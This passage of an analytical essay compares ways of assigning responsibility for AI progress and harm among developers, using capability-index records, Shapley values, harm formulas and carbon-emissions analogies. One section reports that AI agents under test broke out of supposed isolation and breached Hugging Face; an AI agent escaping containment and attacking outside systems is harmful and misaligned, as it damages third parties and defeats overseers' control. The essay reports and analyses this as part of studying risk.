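The simplest way to assign credit is to give each developer the number of points by which its models beat the previous record. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 126.5 in February 2024, when the record was GPT-4's 126.2, so Anthropic gets 0.3 points. The table applies this method to the scores Epoch AI published as of 1 September 2026. The last row uses the rounded scores on Epoch AI's later page about GPT-6 Astra.

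| Period | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 29.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 2024 only | 15.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 only | 7.7 | 4.7 | 0 |
| October to December 2025 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0 |
| January to April 2026 | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |
| After GPT-5.5 Pro, to 3 September 2026 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Over the full three years, OpenAI's lead is too large for any plausible error to change who ranks first. Two of its models, o1-mini and o1, together contributed 12.7 points in the last four months of 2024. They were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since they arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way.

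That may even understate OpenAI's part, because its rivals later set records with reasoning models of their own. But only 19 weeks after o1-mini came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that outscored it, so others may have been close to the same idea anyway.

Meta and SpaceXAI get no credit because neither has held the capability record since GPT-4. This measure counts only records, so a model that comes second by a fraction of a point gets no credit. Meta spent heavily on models that millions of people use, and some of the harms it may be responsible for have nothing to do with whether those models set records.

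### Two releases, two days apart

Each of the three companies comes first in at least one row of the table. Google ranks first if only the last quarter of 2025 is counted, because Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by 2.8 points in November. Anthropic ranks first if the count starts after GPT-5.5 Pro.

The recent case also depends on the order of two releases. The record stood at 162 after GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 raised it to 165 on 1 September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised it to 167 on 3 September. Anthropic therefore gets three of the five points. If the two release dates had been swapped, Astra would have raised the record from 162 to 167, and OpenAI would have had all five points and Anthropic none, though neither model's capability would have changed.

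Finishing its release two days early does not make Anthropic more responsible for the state of AI, because the two companies were working at the same time and either would have raised the record without the other. Subtracting the previous record from each new one gives whichever company released first all the credit for the gain that either would have made. A formula called the Shapley value avoids this by averaging each developer's addition over every possible order of release.

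A longer period reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Adding the September releases to the full count brings OpenAI to about 31 points and leaves Anthropic and Google almost level, at a little under 5 each. Swapping the two releases would put Google clearly ahead of Anthropic again, but OpenAI would be first either way.

### Rounding and revised scores

Rounding alone makes Anthropic's share of the September rise uncertain. A published 162 could be anything from 161.5 to 162.5, and the same margin applies to 165 and 167. Anthropic's share could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 80%, so we can't tell from the rounded figures which company contributed more.

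Epoch AI also recalculates every score when it adds models or benchmarks, so a model's score can change after its release. The contest between GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, changed sides twice:

| Source | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 160 | 161 |
| July 2026 | 161.3 | 161.0 |
| September 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 |

In June, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had taken first place for the first time since 2024. By July, Epoch AI listed GPT-5.5 Pro as the leader. Fable 5 was ahead again in the September scores and had supposedly held the record for 84 days by then. The two models' 90% intervals overlap almost entirely. If their errors were independent, the September scores would imply only about a 60% chance that Fable 5 is more capable.

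The same thing happened to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day in February 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. In July, Opus 4.6's score was 0.8 points above the previous record, so Anthropic would get those points if we listed it before Codex. In September, its score was 0.1 points below the previous record, so Anthropic gets nothing whichever model we list first.

Such errors hardly affect OpenAI's total. If a record-setting model's score is one point too high, its developer gets one point too many and the developer of the next record gets one too few. The error cancels when the same company set both records. OpenAI set the last three records up to April 2026, and its 6.6 points for that run depend only on the record before the run and the record at its end. Each of Google's records came between two of OpenAI's, so errors in their scores don't cancel. Gemini 2.5 Pro added 2 points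 to Google's total in March 2025, but the 90% interval for its score runs from slightly below the previous record to 4.6 points above it.

### Other ways to count

We can also count the records each developer set, measure how long it held the lead, or measure how much its own best model improved, whether or not it set a record. The figures below come from the same September scores. The first three columns cover the period from the release of GPT-4 to 1 September 2026, and the last compares each developer's best model at the end of August 2025 with its best a year later.

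| | Records after GPT-4 | Points of credit | Days in the lead | Own improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 29.3 | 1,020 | 11.7 |
| Google | 2 | 4.7 | 39 | 11.3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.3 | 208 | 18.0 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.1 |
| SpaceXAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.2 |

Google has twice Anthropic's points, but Anthropic has more records and has led for five times as long. The number of records is the weakest of these measures, because a company that often releases small improvements will set more records than one that saves them up for a single large release. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o1-mini each count as one record, though the first was a rise of 0.3 points and the second a rise of 6.6.

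The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that Epoch AI's chart of time in the lead can be read in two ways. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, more than a third of OpenAI's total, which shows how long rivals took to catch up. But no model, including OpenAI's own later ones, raised the record during that time. A ranking by days in the lead would make this the most irresponsible year in the data, even though a company that wanted to slow AI down would welcome it.

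Meta improved the most of the five developers, as the last column shows, but still ended up behind the other four. Its best model scored 133.0 in August 2025 (Llama 4 Maverick) and 155.2 a year later (Muse Spark 1.2). A developer that is far behind can improve quickly by learning what the leaders have already shown to be possible, so this measure singles out latecomers, much as the growth factor does for compute. The ranking also depends on the starting date. If we start from the end of 2024, Anthropic comes first with 28.2 points and Meta second with 26.2. OpenAI comes last with 19.0, but only because o1 had already put it well ahead.

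Another measure is how long each record stood before a rival equalled it. When we hold a company responsible for progress, we usually want to know how much later the same capability would have arrived without it, and this measure comes closest to answering that. No other company matched OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, until Gemini 3 Pro appeared 31 weeks later. GPT-5 led its nearest rival by about 15 weeks. Rivals matched each of Google's two records in less than four weeks, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5 each stayed ahead of other companies' models for about 12 weeks. Google therefore brought progress forward by less time than Anthropic did, despite contributing more points.

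Even this measure can depend on a tiny difference. SpaceXAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 12 weeks. If we count that as a match, o3's lead shrinks from 31 weeks to 12. The comparison also assumes that rivals would have released the same models on the same dates whatever OpenAI did. If they hurried because of o3 or learned from it, they would have taken longer without it, and its true effect was larger.

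Each developer's share of the growth also depends on the unit. Suppose that every five ECI points doubled the time horizon throughout the period, and that we gave credit for hours added to the horizon instead of points. The latest records would then dominate, because each doubling adds as many hours as all the earlier ones together. GPT-5.5 Pro's 3.2 points would account for about a third of all growth since GPT-4, and the 12.7 points of o1-mini and o1 for only about 5%. Fable 5's 0.8 points would count for almost as much as Google's two records combined, putting Anthropic roughly level with Google. OpenAI would lead under either unit. But someone who expects danger to rise with the length of the tasks an AI can do alone has reason to give recent releases more weight than they get in the index.

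### The same model with different scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that gives a model the task and carries out its moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing long sequences of information. OpenAI quoted the 99.9% when it announced the model.

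Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other companies' models, since the Standard harness gives none of them special help. The higher score may better show what Astra can do for someone who uses it with OpenAI's own tools. It also seems more relevant if the concern is what a criminal could do with a model. In that case, a fair comparison of developers would need every rival's score with its own best harness.

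If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, a model that scores 99.9% would be about 30 points above one that scores 62.7% on a scale like the ECI's. After GPT-4, the ECI record took three years to rise that much. A score so close to 100% is a poor estimate of capability, because a wide range of capabilities would produce it, but the example shows how much of an apparent jump can come from the software around a model.

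The measured gain in capability also depends on how much time each model is allowed. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The gain is 6.9 percentage points if we ignore time, and would presumably be larger if we stopped both models after 40 minutes.

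METR's time horizons raise similar problems. In June 2026, METR gave three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard them as robust. Three months earlier, it had corrected an assumption in its statistical model, which cut the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. Comparing a horizon from before the correction with one from after it would understate the growth in capability between them.

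Epoch AI's index reduces such effects by combining more than 50 benchmarks, so one unusual result cannot move a score very far. It doesn't remove them, because many of the scores come from developers, who choose which results to publish. Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards as a check. Log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, would avoid the choice of benchmarks but has other problems.

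### More capability from the same compute

A developer can improve its models without adding compute by using the compute it has more efficiently. Researchers find better training methods, prepare better data and learn to get more out of a finished model. A convenient way to combine the two is

effective compute = training compute × efficiency.

If efficiency doubles every year, a developer whose compute stays the same can, after three years, train a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. A developer whose compute also quadruples every year increases its effective compute eightfold each year.

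DeepSeek is an unusually clear example because it publishes enough about its models for outsiders to estimate their training compute. According to Epoch AI's July figures, its reasoning model of May 2025 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scores 142.0. DeepSeek-V3.2, released six months later, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 146.6, a gain of 4.6 points with 5% more training compute. Some of the gain may reflect tuning to benchmarks, which Epoch AI suspects is more common among developers that publish their weights, as DeepSeek does.

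Differences in efficiency also help explain why the largest known training run, Grok 4's, did not produce a record. GPT-5, released four weeks later, scored 3 points higher, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a seventh of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok 4. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro had also passed Grok 4, with about a fiftieth of its training compute.

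These comparisons leave out two other uses of compute. A reasoning model uses more compute each time it answers, and the training figure doesn't include that. The ECI doesn't show it either, because Epoch AI gives a model one score whether it thinks briefly or at length. Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments, which produce many efficiency gains. Finding a more efficient training method therefore depends partly on having many chips, and the company that owns those chips may have paid for an improvement that later lets others train with fewer.

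Unlike chips, efficiency gains spread from one developer to others, which matters for judging responsibility. When a developer publishes a better training method, every rival can adopt it, and whichever company releases the best model sets the resulting records. A company could add a great deal to the world's AI capability by publishing such methods and still rank low by both compute and records.

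*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using scores like these, together with compute estimates, to measure how fast efficiency improves across the field. The method could also help detect a sudden acceleration, which might happen if AI systems took over much of the research. But it works only for models whose training compute is known at least roughly. Epoch AI's table gives no compute estimate for any of the record-setting models of 2026, so it cannot be used to calculate how much of the latest rise came from efficiency and how much from more chips.

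### Models that developers keep to themselves

All the credit so far goes by the date of release. OpenAI's o3 shows what difference this makes. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in between, set a record, and earned 2 points. If we dated o3 by its announcement, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have arrived after a more capable model and earned nothing, and Google's total since GPT-4 would fall from 4.7 points to 2.8. (This assumes that the version OpenAI had in December was as good as the one it released.)

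We know about o3 only because OpenAI chose to announce it. A developer can use a model privately for months, and outsiders may never learn when it reached a given level. Epoch AI's July table lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, but gives neither a general score. If that version of Mythos was already ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, Anthropic had already made the advance that OpenAI gets credit for.

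Companies' own measurements cannot easily fill the gap. According to a third-party summary of Epoch AI's work, Anthropic runs a private version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Too few of its models have scores on both the private and public versions for the two to be comparable.

Withholding a model from the public can reduce some risks, such as misuse by criminals, but it does less to prevent someone from stealing the model or the developer from using it to speed up work on the next one. A developer that withholds a dangerous model gets no credit for a record, whether it stops using the model or lets its own researchers use it every day.

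## Which harms from AI accumulate, and which do not?

Some harms from AI build up year after year, so all of a developer's past activity contributes to them. Others depend on the most capable system in existence at the time, or on how quickly capability is rising, and for these a long record of heavy compute use may not matter. We need to know how a developer's activity causes a particular harm before we can choose between ranking developers by compute and ranking them by capability.

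### Four ways activity becomes harm

Some harms are sums over time. If x₁ is a developer's activity in the first year, x₂ its activity in the second and so on, then

harm = k × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ),

where k is the harm that one unit of activity does. Carbon dioxide from data centres works like this, because much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. According to the International Energy Agency, which Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, cites, the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and could use more than 945 by 2030. At half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the world average, the 2024 figure comes to about 0.2 billion tonnes, or half a percent of the world's fossil emissions. (That covers all data centres, including those that do no AI.) The value of k differs between developers,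 since a chip that runs on hydroelectric power emits far less than the same chip on coal power.

Published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, also accumulate. Anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall it. The danger doesn't grow in proportion to the number of downloadable models, though, because adding more mediocre models doesn't produce a dangerous one.

Other harms fade. If a share r of the harm survives from each year to the next, then

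harm in year n = k × (xₙ + r·xₙ₋₁ + r²·xₙ₋₂ + …).

Faulty code is an example of a harm that fades. Programmers who rely on AI may introduce flaws that leave software open to attack until somebody fixes them. If half the flaws survive each year, those from five years ago have only 3% of their original effect. If activity stays constant, the total harm levels off at 1/(1 − r) times the harm from one year's activity, where r is the share that survives each year. When r is one half, the total levels off at twice one year's harm. If the harm didn't fade, the total would keep growing until the activity stopped.

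Misuse often depends on a maximum:

harm = k × max(c₁, c₂, c₃, …),

where each c is the danger posed by one of the systems that an attacker could get hold of. A criminal with a choice of twenty models will use the one that suits the crime best, and the other nineteen make little difference. The list includes every developer's systems, so a company can have a huge amount of compute and contribute nothing to the maximum. The most dangerous available system need not be the most capable one either, because a slightly weaker model without safeguards may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses to help. A developer can lower the maximum by withdrawing a model, but only if it never published the weights.

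The last formula concerns the rate of change:

harm in year n = k × (rise in capability − rise that safeguards can absorb),

or zero if safeguards keep up. Safeguards here include safety tests, software patches and laws, all of which take time to prepare. A rise in capability that does no damage over four years could do a lot in one. The Epoch Capabilities Index can measure the rise in capability, but there is no agreed scale for measuring how fast safeguards improve. It is also unclear how long a shortfall lasts. If society never catches up, each year's shortfall adds to the last and the harm becomes a sum. If a quiet year lets it catch up, the harm fades.

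### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

The breach took a few days, and OpenAI's total compute explains very little of it. The breach required capable agents and a failure to contain them. A developer with a tenth of the compute could have caused the same breach if its agents had been as capable and its containment as weak. Of the four formulas, the maximum fits this breach best, although it leaves out containment.

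Total activity still affects how often such episodes happen. If each test has a probability p of going badly wrong, the probability that at least one of n tests does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, this probability is about 10% for a hundred tests and 63% for a thousand. A developer that runs ten times as many tests therefore needs better containment to be equally safe. The formula assumes that tests are independent and that nobody learns from a near miss, so it probably exaggerates the risk for a careful developer.

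### Two invented developers

Suppose developer A uses 100 units of compute a year for three years and barely improves its models. Developer B starts small, grows fourfold each year and ends with the most capable model. The capability scores below are on an invented scale.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's compute | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A's best model | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| B's compute | 5 | 20 | 80 |
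| B's best model | 30 | 45 | 70 |

Suppose also that half of any fading harm survives from one year to the next, that safeguards can absorb a rise of 10 points a year, and that k is 1 throughout. At the end of year 3 the formulas give these results:

| Formula | A | B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of compute | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 5 + 20 + 80 = 105 | A |
| Fading sum of compute | 100 + 50 + 25 = 175 | 80 + 10 + 1.25 = 91.25 | A |
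| Maximum capability | 52 | 70 | B |
| Rise in capability beyond 10 points | 0 | 25 − 10 = 15 | B |

A used more compute than B in every year, so it ranks first on the fading sum however fast the harm fades. The maximum ranks B first only if we apply it to capability. Applied to compute, it gives 100 for A and 80 for B, which puts A first even though its models are no longer the most dangerous. The right formula can therefore still give the wrong ranking if the quantity we put into it is a poor measure of danger.

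The rate formula also identifies B sooner. In year 2, A still had the better model, 51 to 45, but B's had just improved by 15 points, 5 more than safeguards could absorb.

If B's compute quadruples again in year 4, to 320 units, its running total reaches 425 and passes A's 400, erasing the 195-unit lead that A built up over the first three years.

### Annual and cumulative carbon emissions

Countries have disagreed about how to count carbon emissions since climate negotiations began. China emits the most each year, about two and a half times as much as the United States, but the United States has emitted the most in total. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) gives China 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions and the United States 13%, or about 12 billion and 5 billion tonnes in 2026. *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026) puts US emissions since 1850 at 542 billion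 tonnes and China's at 336 billion, about three fifths as much, including emissions from cement and from changes in land use such as deforestation.

The physical argument for measuring cumulative emissions is that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. MIT Technology Review's *The U.S. and Europe Are Mostly to Blame for the Climate Conundrum* (2015) explains that the long-term effects depend on humanity's total emissions, so a tonne emitted in 1900 counts as much toward any limit on warming as a tonne emitted in 2026. Scientists express the limit as a carbon budget, and Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that 150 billion tonnes remain before warming passes 1.5 °C, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Annual emissions are more useful for deciding where to make cuts, because nobody can reduce past emissions.

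A ranking by growth would single out a third country, India. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that India's fossil emissions will rise by 4.4% this year, while China's fall by 0.9% and the United States' by 1.3%. But India accounts for only 8% of the world's fossil emissions, a quarter of China's share. Growth factors single out small AI developers in the same way.

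Countries' rankings by cumulative emissions change slowly. The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026) gives 435 billion tonnes for the United States and 285 billion for China, leaving out land use. At 2026 rates, China would need a little over twenty years to close that gap. Evans and Viisainen (2024) reported in *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU* that China had already passed the European Union. Their report came during the United Nations climate talks in Baku, where negotiators were invoking historical responsibility in an argument over who should pay for climate finance. Population also matters to that argument. Evans finds that the United States' cumulative emissions per head of today's population are about seven times China's and 25 times India's.

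### Methane and the choice of gas

Methane behaves like the fading sum. It breaks down in the air after about twelve years on average, so hardly any of the methane a country released fifty years ago is still there. If a country's emissions stay constant, the amount of its methane in the air stays roughly constant too, while its carbon dioxide keeps accumulating. Methane still does a lot of damage while it lasts. CORDIS's *Identifying the culprits of global warming since pre-industrial times* attributes 0.41 °C of warming up to 2021 to methane and 1.11 °C to carbon dioxide.

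Statisticians add the two gases together by converting methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, and the result depends on the period they consider. A tonne of methane causes about as much warming as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, but about as much as 80 tonnes over twenty years. Including other gases also changes national shares. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) puts China at 29.5% of all greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 and the United States at 11.1%, both a little below their shares of fossil carbon dioxide.

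An AI ranking that combined lasting harms, such as data-centre emissions, with fading ones, such as faulty code, would need a similar conversion. The relative weight of each harm would again depend on how far ahead we look, and there is no physics from which to calculate it.

### The choice of start date

The choice of start date can change whether the United States or China has the larger climate debt. In *Valuing Climate Liability*, Mitchell, Robinson and Tahmasebi (2021) converted past emissions into a dollar debt. They priced a tonne emitted in 2030 at $50 and reduced the price by 2% for each earlier year, so a tonne from 1990 costs about $23. They then calculated the debt with and without emissions from before 1989, roughly when governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess the science.

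| Method | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Every tonne since 1751 counts equally | 25.1% | 13.0% |
| Older tonnes cost less | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| Older tonnes cost less, and those before 1989 cost nothing | 19.1% | 21.3% |

The discount has the form of a fading sum with r at about 0.98, even though the carbon dioxide itself hasn't faded. Mitchell and colleagues justify it partly because damage rises faster than temperature, so they regard recent emissions as more harmful, and partly because people now know more about the damage. The 1989 cut-off is based only on what people knew, and it removes 48% of all emissions from the calculation. It is therefore reasonable for judging blame but poor for measuring contribution, because a tonne emitted in 1950 warms the planet whether or not anyone understood the effect at the time.

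The right cut-off date may also differ between the parties. *The Evolution of Corporate Accountability for Climate Change* (Heede, 2022) describes a 1959 meeting at which the physicist Edward Teller told about 300 academics and oil executives that burning fossil fuels could melt the icecaps. A cut-off of 1989 would be generous to any company whose executives attended. AI developers have even less excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned about the dangers of advanced AI since they were founded, so they can hardly claim that nobody knew of the risk when they began.

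### Emissions by fuel producer

All these figures assign emissions to the country where they occur, but the same emissions could be assigned to the company that extracted the fuel or to the people who bought the goods made with it. Heede's Climate Accountability Institute used production records from the largest oil, gas and coal companies to calculate the emissions from their operations and from customers burning their fuel. Seven eighths of the total came from customers' use of the fuel. On this basis, the twenty largest producers account for about 35% of fossil emissions between 1965 and 2020, led by Saudi Aramco with 4.35%, Gazprom with 3.20% and Chevron with 3.00%.

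Attributing emissions to producers reduces a very large number of emitters to a short list. Carbon Majors (2024), a database that grew out of this work, traces 72% of the world's fossil and cement carbon dioxide emissions since 1751 to 122 producers. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that 32 companies accounted for more than half of that year's fossil fuel carbon emissions, down from 38 companies five years earlier. State-owned companies account for over half of the 2024 emissions in Carbon Majors' *2024 Data Update* (2026), so much of the responsibility still falls on governments. The update also describes lawsuits that rely on the database, and some American states have passed laws to recover climate costs from producers.

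Oil companies reply that they are meeting their customers' demand. Heede answers that the fuels cause damage when customers use them as intended, and that producers knew this early.

In AI, the equivalent of the fuel producer could be either a chipmaker such as Nvidia or the developer that uses its chips. If it is the chipmaker, attribution by producer might put Nvidia at the top of a list on which it otherwise doesn't appear. If it is the developer, its customers correspond to motorists. Heede's answer fits AI less well in either case, because driving a petrol car always emits carbon dioxide, whereas most chips and models do no serious harm when people use them as intended.

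### Historical responsibility and Zahar's objection

The argument for historical responsibility is that the countries that industrialised first owe more today because of their past emissions. Zahar (2022), in *"Historical Responsibility" for Climate Change in Historical Perspective*, sets out two versions before rejecting both. In the first, the early industrialisers caused more than their share of the damage that poorer countries now suffer. In the second, the atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of carbon dioxide, and those countries used up most of that capacity before others could develop. On either version, they should cut their emissions faster than the treaties require, or pay more to help other countries adapt.

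The cumulative figures strongly support this argument. The United States has 4% of the world's population but has produced more than a fifth of human carbon dioxide emissions since 1850. The 1992 United Nations climate convention partly reflects the argument, since it includes the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" and calls for developed countries to take the lead.

Zahar's first objection is that nobody knows how much each country emitted before 1990. Borders moved, states appeared and disappeared, and some of the countries now making the accusation may have increased their own emissions just as fast by clearing forests. This is a fair warning about land use, where records are weakest, but it is less persuasive about totals. Beynon, Wickstead and Veale compared many datasets and found that estimates of total emissions differ significantly, but that developed countries'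 share is fairly consistent, at about half of all greenhouse gases since 1850. The oldest and least certain years also matter least, because fossil emissions in the mid-1890s were less than a twentieth of their 2018 level. When Mitchell and colleagues discard everything before 1989, the United States still owes 19% of the debt.

His second objection is that every country benefited from the early emissions. Britain and a few other countries burned coal to develop steam engines, railways and farm machinery, and every country then adopted these inventions as fast as it could. Zahar concludes that the adopters are as much at fault as the inventors, and that they have no standing to complain about the harm because they took the benefits.

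That reasoning may excuse the emissions that went into inventing the steam engine. It is a much weaker excuse for the emissions that came afterwards, which make up the great majority of the total. Two countries can adopt the same technology and use very different amounts of it, and a country that adopted railways did not agree to let another burn many times as much fuel per person for the next century. Zahar says he is concerned with roughly the first hundred years after 1750, and his argument is strongest for that period.

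An AI developer such as Google could defend itself in a similar way. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and every leading developer now builds on it. By Zahar's logic, the companies that adopted the design share responsibility for what followed. But a critic could use the same history against Google, since publishing the design helped all its rivals advance.

### Where the carbon comparison fails

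A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it. A unit of compute has no such fixed effect, because the same chips could run a weather forecast or help someone write malware. Christoph wants regulators to cap the compute that goes into high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits for it, much as the European Union does with carbon. Yet he warns that "compute is not harm". His permits therefore include a risk multiplier, which is lower for developers that independent evaluators judge to be safer:

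permits needed = compute × risk multiplier.

If evaluators gave developer A in the invented example a multiplier of 0.5 and developer B one of 1.5, then in year 3 A would need 50 permits for its 100 units and B would need 120 for its 80. This reverses their order, as the multipliers are meant to do. But Christoph recommends compute because outsiders can verify it without making subjective judgements about what a model can do. Setting a multiplier requires those judgements, so whoever sets the multipliers would largely decide which developer ranked first.

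Compute also has no equivalent of a carbon budget. Climate scientists can estimate how many more tonnes would bring the world to 1.5 °C of warming, so a country that emits more leaves less for everyone else. That is why the cake-sharing version of historical responsibility makes sense for carbon. Nobody has identified a total amount of compute beyond which AI becomes dangerous, and if better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, any such total would shrink too.

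Growth rates matter just as much. Fossil emissions rose by an average of 0.9% a year over the past decade, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026), while the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. The year 2025 accounts for only 1.6% of the carbon dioxide humanity has emitted since 1850, calculated from the published totals. For an AI developer whose compute quadruples every year, the latest year accounts for three quarters of all the compute it has ever used.

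The 1989 cut-off excludes nearly half of the world's emissions, while ignoring everything before 2024 would exclude only about 6% of OpenAI's estimated compute to date. Zahar objects to gaps in the early carbon records, but similar gaps matter less for AI because early compute is a small share of the total.

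## How can responsibility be divided when several developers contribute?

A developer accused of making AI more dangerous can often reply that a rival would have built much the same system a few weeks later. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has given this reason for speeding up. He said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, quotes the remark to illustrate a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off.

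The trouble with this reply is that it can be true of every developer at once. Suppose five developers release equally capable models, and criminals use them to do $500 million of damage. If any one of the five had not released its model, the criminals would have used another and done the same damage. No developer made a difference on its own, although the five together made all of the damage possible.

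### Three rules of division

Of the two record-setting releases in September 2026, Anthropic's model alone would have raised the capability record by 3 points and OpenAI's by 5. Together they raised it by 5, because the record depends only on the best model. We can divide those 5 points by release order, by how much each developer added given the other's release, or by the Shapley value, which averages a developer's addition over every possible order.

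| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release order, Anthropic first | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Difference made, given the other | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

Release order gives Anthropic 3 points only because it released two days earlier. The difference-made rule avoids that problem but leaves 3 of the 5 points unassigned. Without Anthropic, the record would still have risen by 5, so Anthropic gets nothing. Without OpenAI, it would have risen by 3, so OpenAI gets 2. The rule assigns the remaining 3 points to neither company because either could have supplied them.

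The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, averages what each developer adds across every order in which they could join. Two developers can join in only two orders. If Anthropic comes first, it adds 3 and OpenAI adds 2. If OpenAI comes first, it adds 5 and Anthropic adds nothing. Anthropic's average is (3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.5, and OpenAI's is (2 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3.5. We get the same answer by splitting equally the 3 points that both could supply and giving OpenAI the 2 that only it could. Economists use this method to divide the cost of a runway among airlines. All the airlines share the cost of the length that the smallest planes need, and only those with bigger planes pay for the rest.

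The method also applies to timing, the subject of the "weeks later" reply. Suppose a model enables $10 million of damage a week, and a rival releases an equivalent 12 weeks later that criminals could use just as well. Over a year, the damage is $520 million. Release order assigns all of it to the first developer. The difference-made rule assigns that developer only the $120 million from the first 12 weeks and leaves the other $400 million unassigned. The Shapley value assigns $320 million to the first developer and $200 million to the rival. Being quickly followed therefore reduces the first developer's share, but by much less than the reply suggests.

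The difference-made rule errs in the opposite direction when a harm could not have happened without each of several contributors. The hospital break-in required both the developer's model and the cloud company's chips, so the rule assigns each company the entire harm, and the shares add up to 200%. The Shapley value assigns each company half.

### What the Shapley value assumes

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Developers whose additions are always equal get equal shares. A developer that never adds anything gets nothing. Dividing two harms separately and adding up each developer's shares gives the same result as dividing them together. These are reasonable conditions for dividing contribution, but none of them concerns fault. If we include the criminal in the hospital case, the rule gives the criminal, the developer and the cloud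 company a third each, though few people would divide the blame equally.

We also have to decide who belongs on the list. Suppose a second cloud company would have rented the criminal the same chips. If we include it along with the developer and the first cloud company, the rule gives it a sixth of the harm, although it did nothing. It seems better to list only those who took part. A developer then can't reduce its share by pointing to a rival that might have built the same model but never did. Its share would still fall if more developers took part. Each of the five developers in the opening example answers for $100 million, and if a sixth joined them, each would answer for only $83 million without being any more careful.

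The rule also requires a lot of information. Five developers can form 31 different groups, and we would have to know how far each group would have got without the other developers, but we can observe only the group that existed.

A rough calculation from Epoch AI's scores shows how much the division of credit depends on such guesses. By early September 2026, OpenAI's best model was 41 points above GPT-4, Anthropic's 39 and Meta's 29. If we ignore all other developers and assume that each of these three would have got as far alone, their Shapley values are 16.7 points for OpenAI, 14.7 for Anthropic and 9.7 for Meta. But Meta, which gets no credit when points are assigned by release order, probably learned from the leaders' work. If it would have gained only 9 points alone, its share falls to 3.

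### Provoking rivals

In a race, developers affect one another's work, which this section has so far treated as independent. A release by one company can make another spend more or release sooner. According to Friedman, the first company to market with a very capable model could win customers, investors and even geopolitical influence. A company that moves computing power from capability to safety therefore risks falling behind rivals that don't.

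We can put provocation into the September example. Suppose OpenAI would have lifted the record by only 4 points if Anthropic had not been competing with it. Together they still reach 5. If Anthropic comes first, the additions are 3 and 2, and if OpenAI comes first, they are 4 and 1. The Shapley value becomes 2 for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI. The two companies thus split the provoked point, with half of it moving from OpenAI's account to Anthropic's. (The provocation is invented. Two releases two days apart tell us nothing about whether either company hurried because of the other.)

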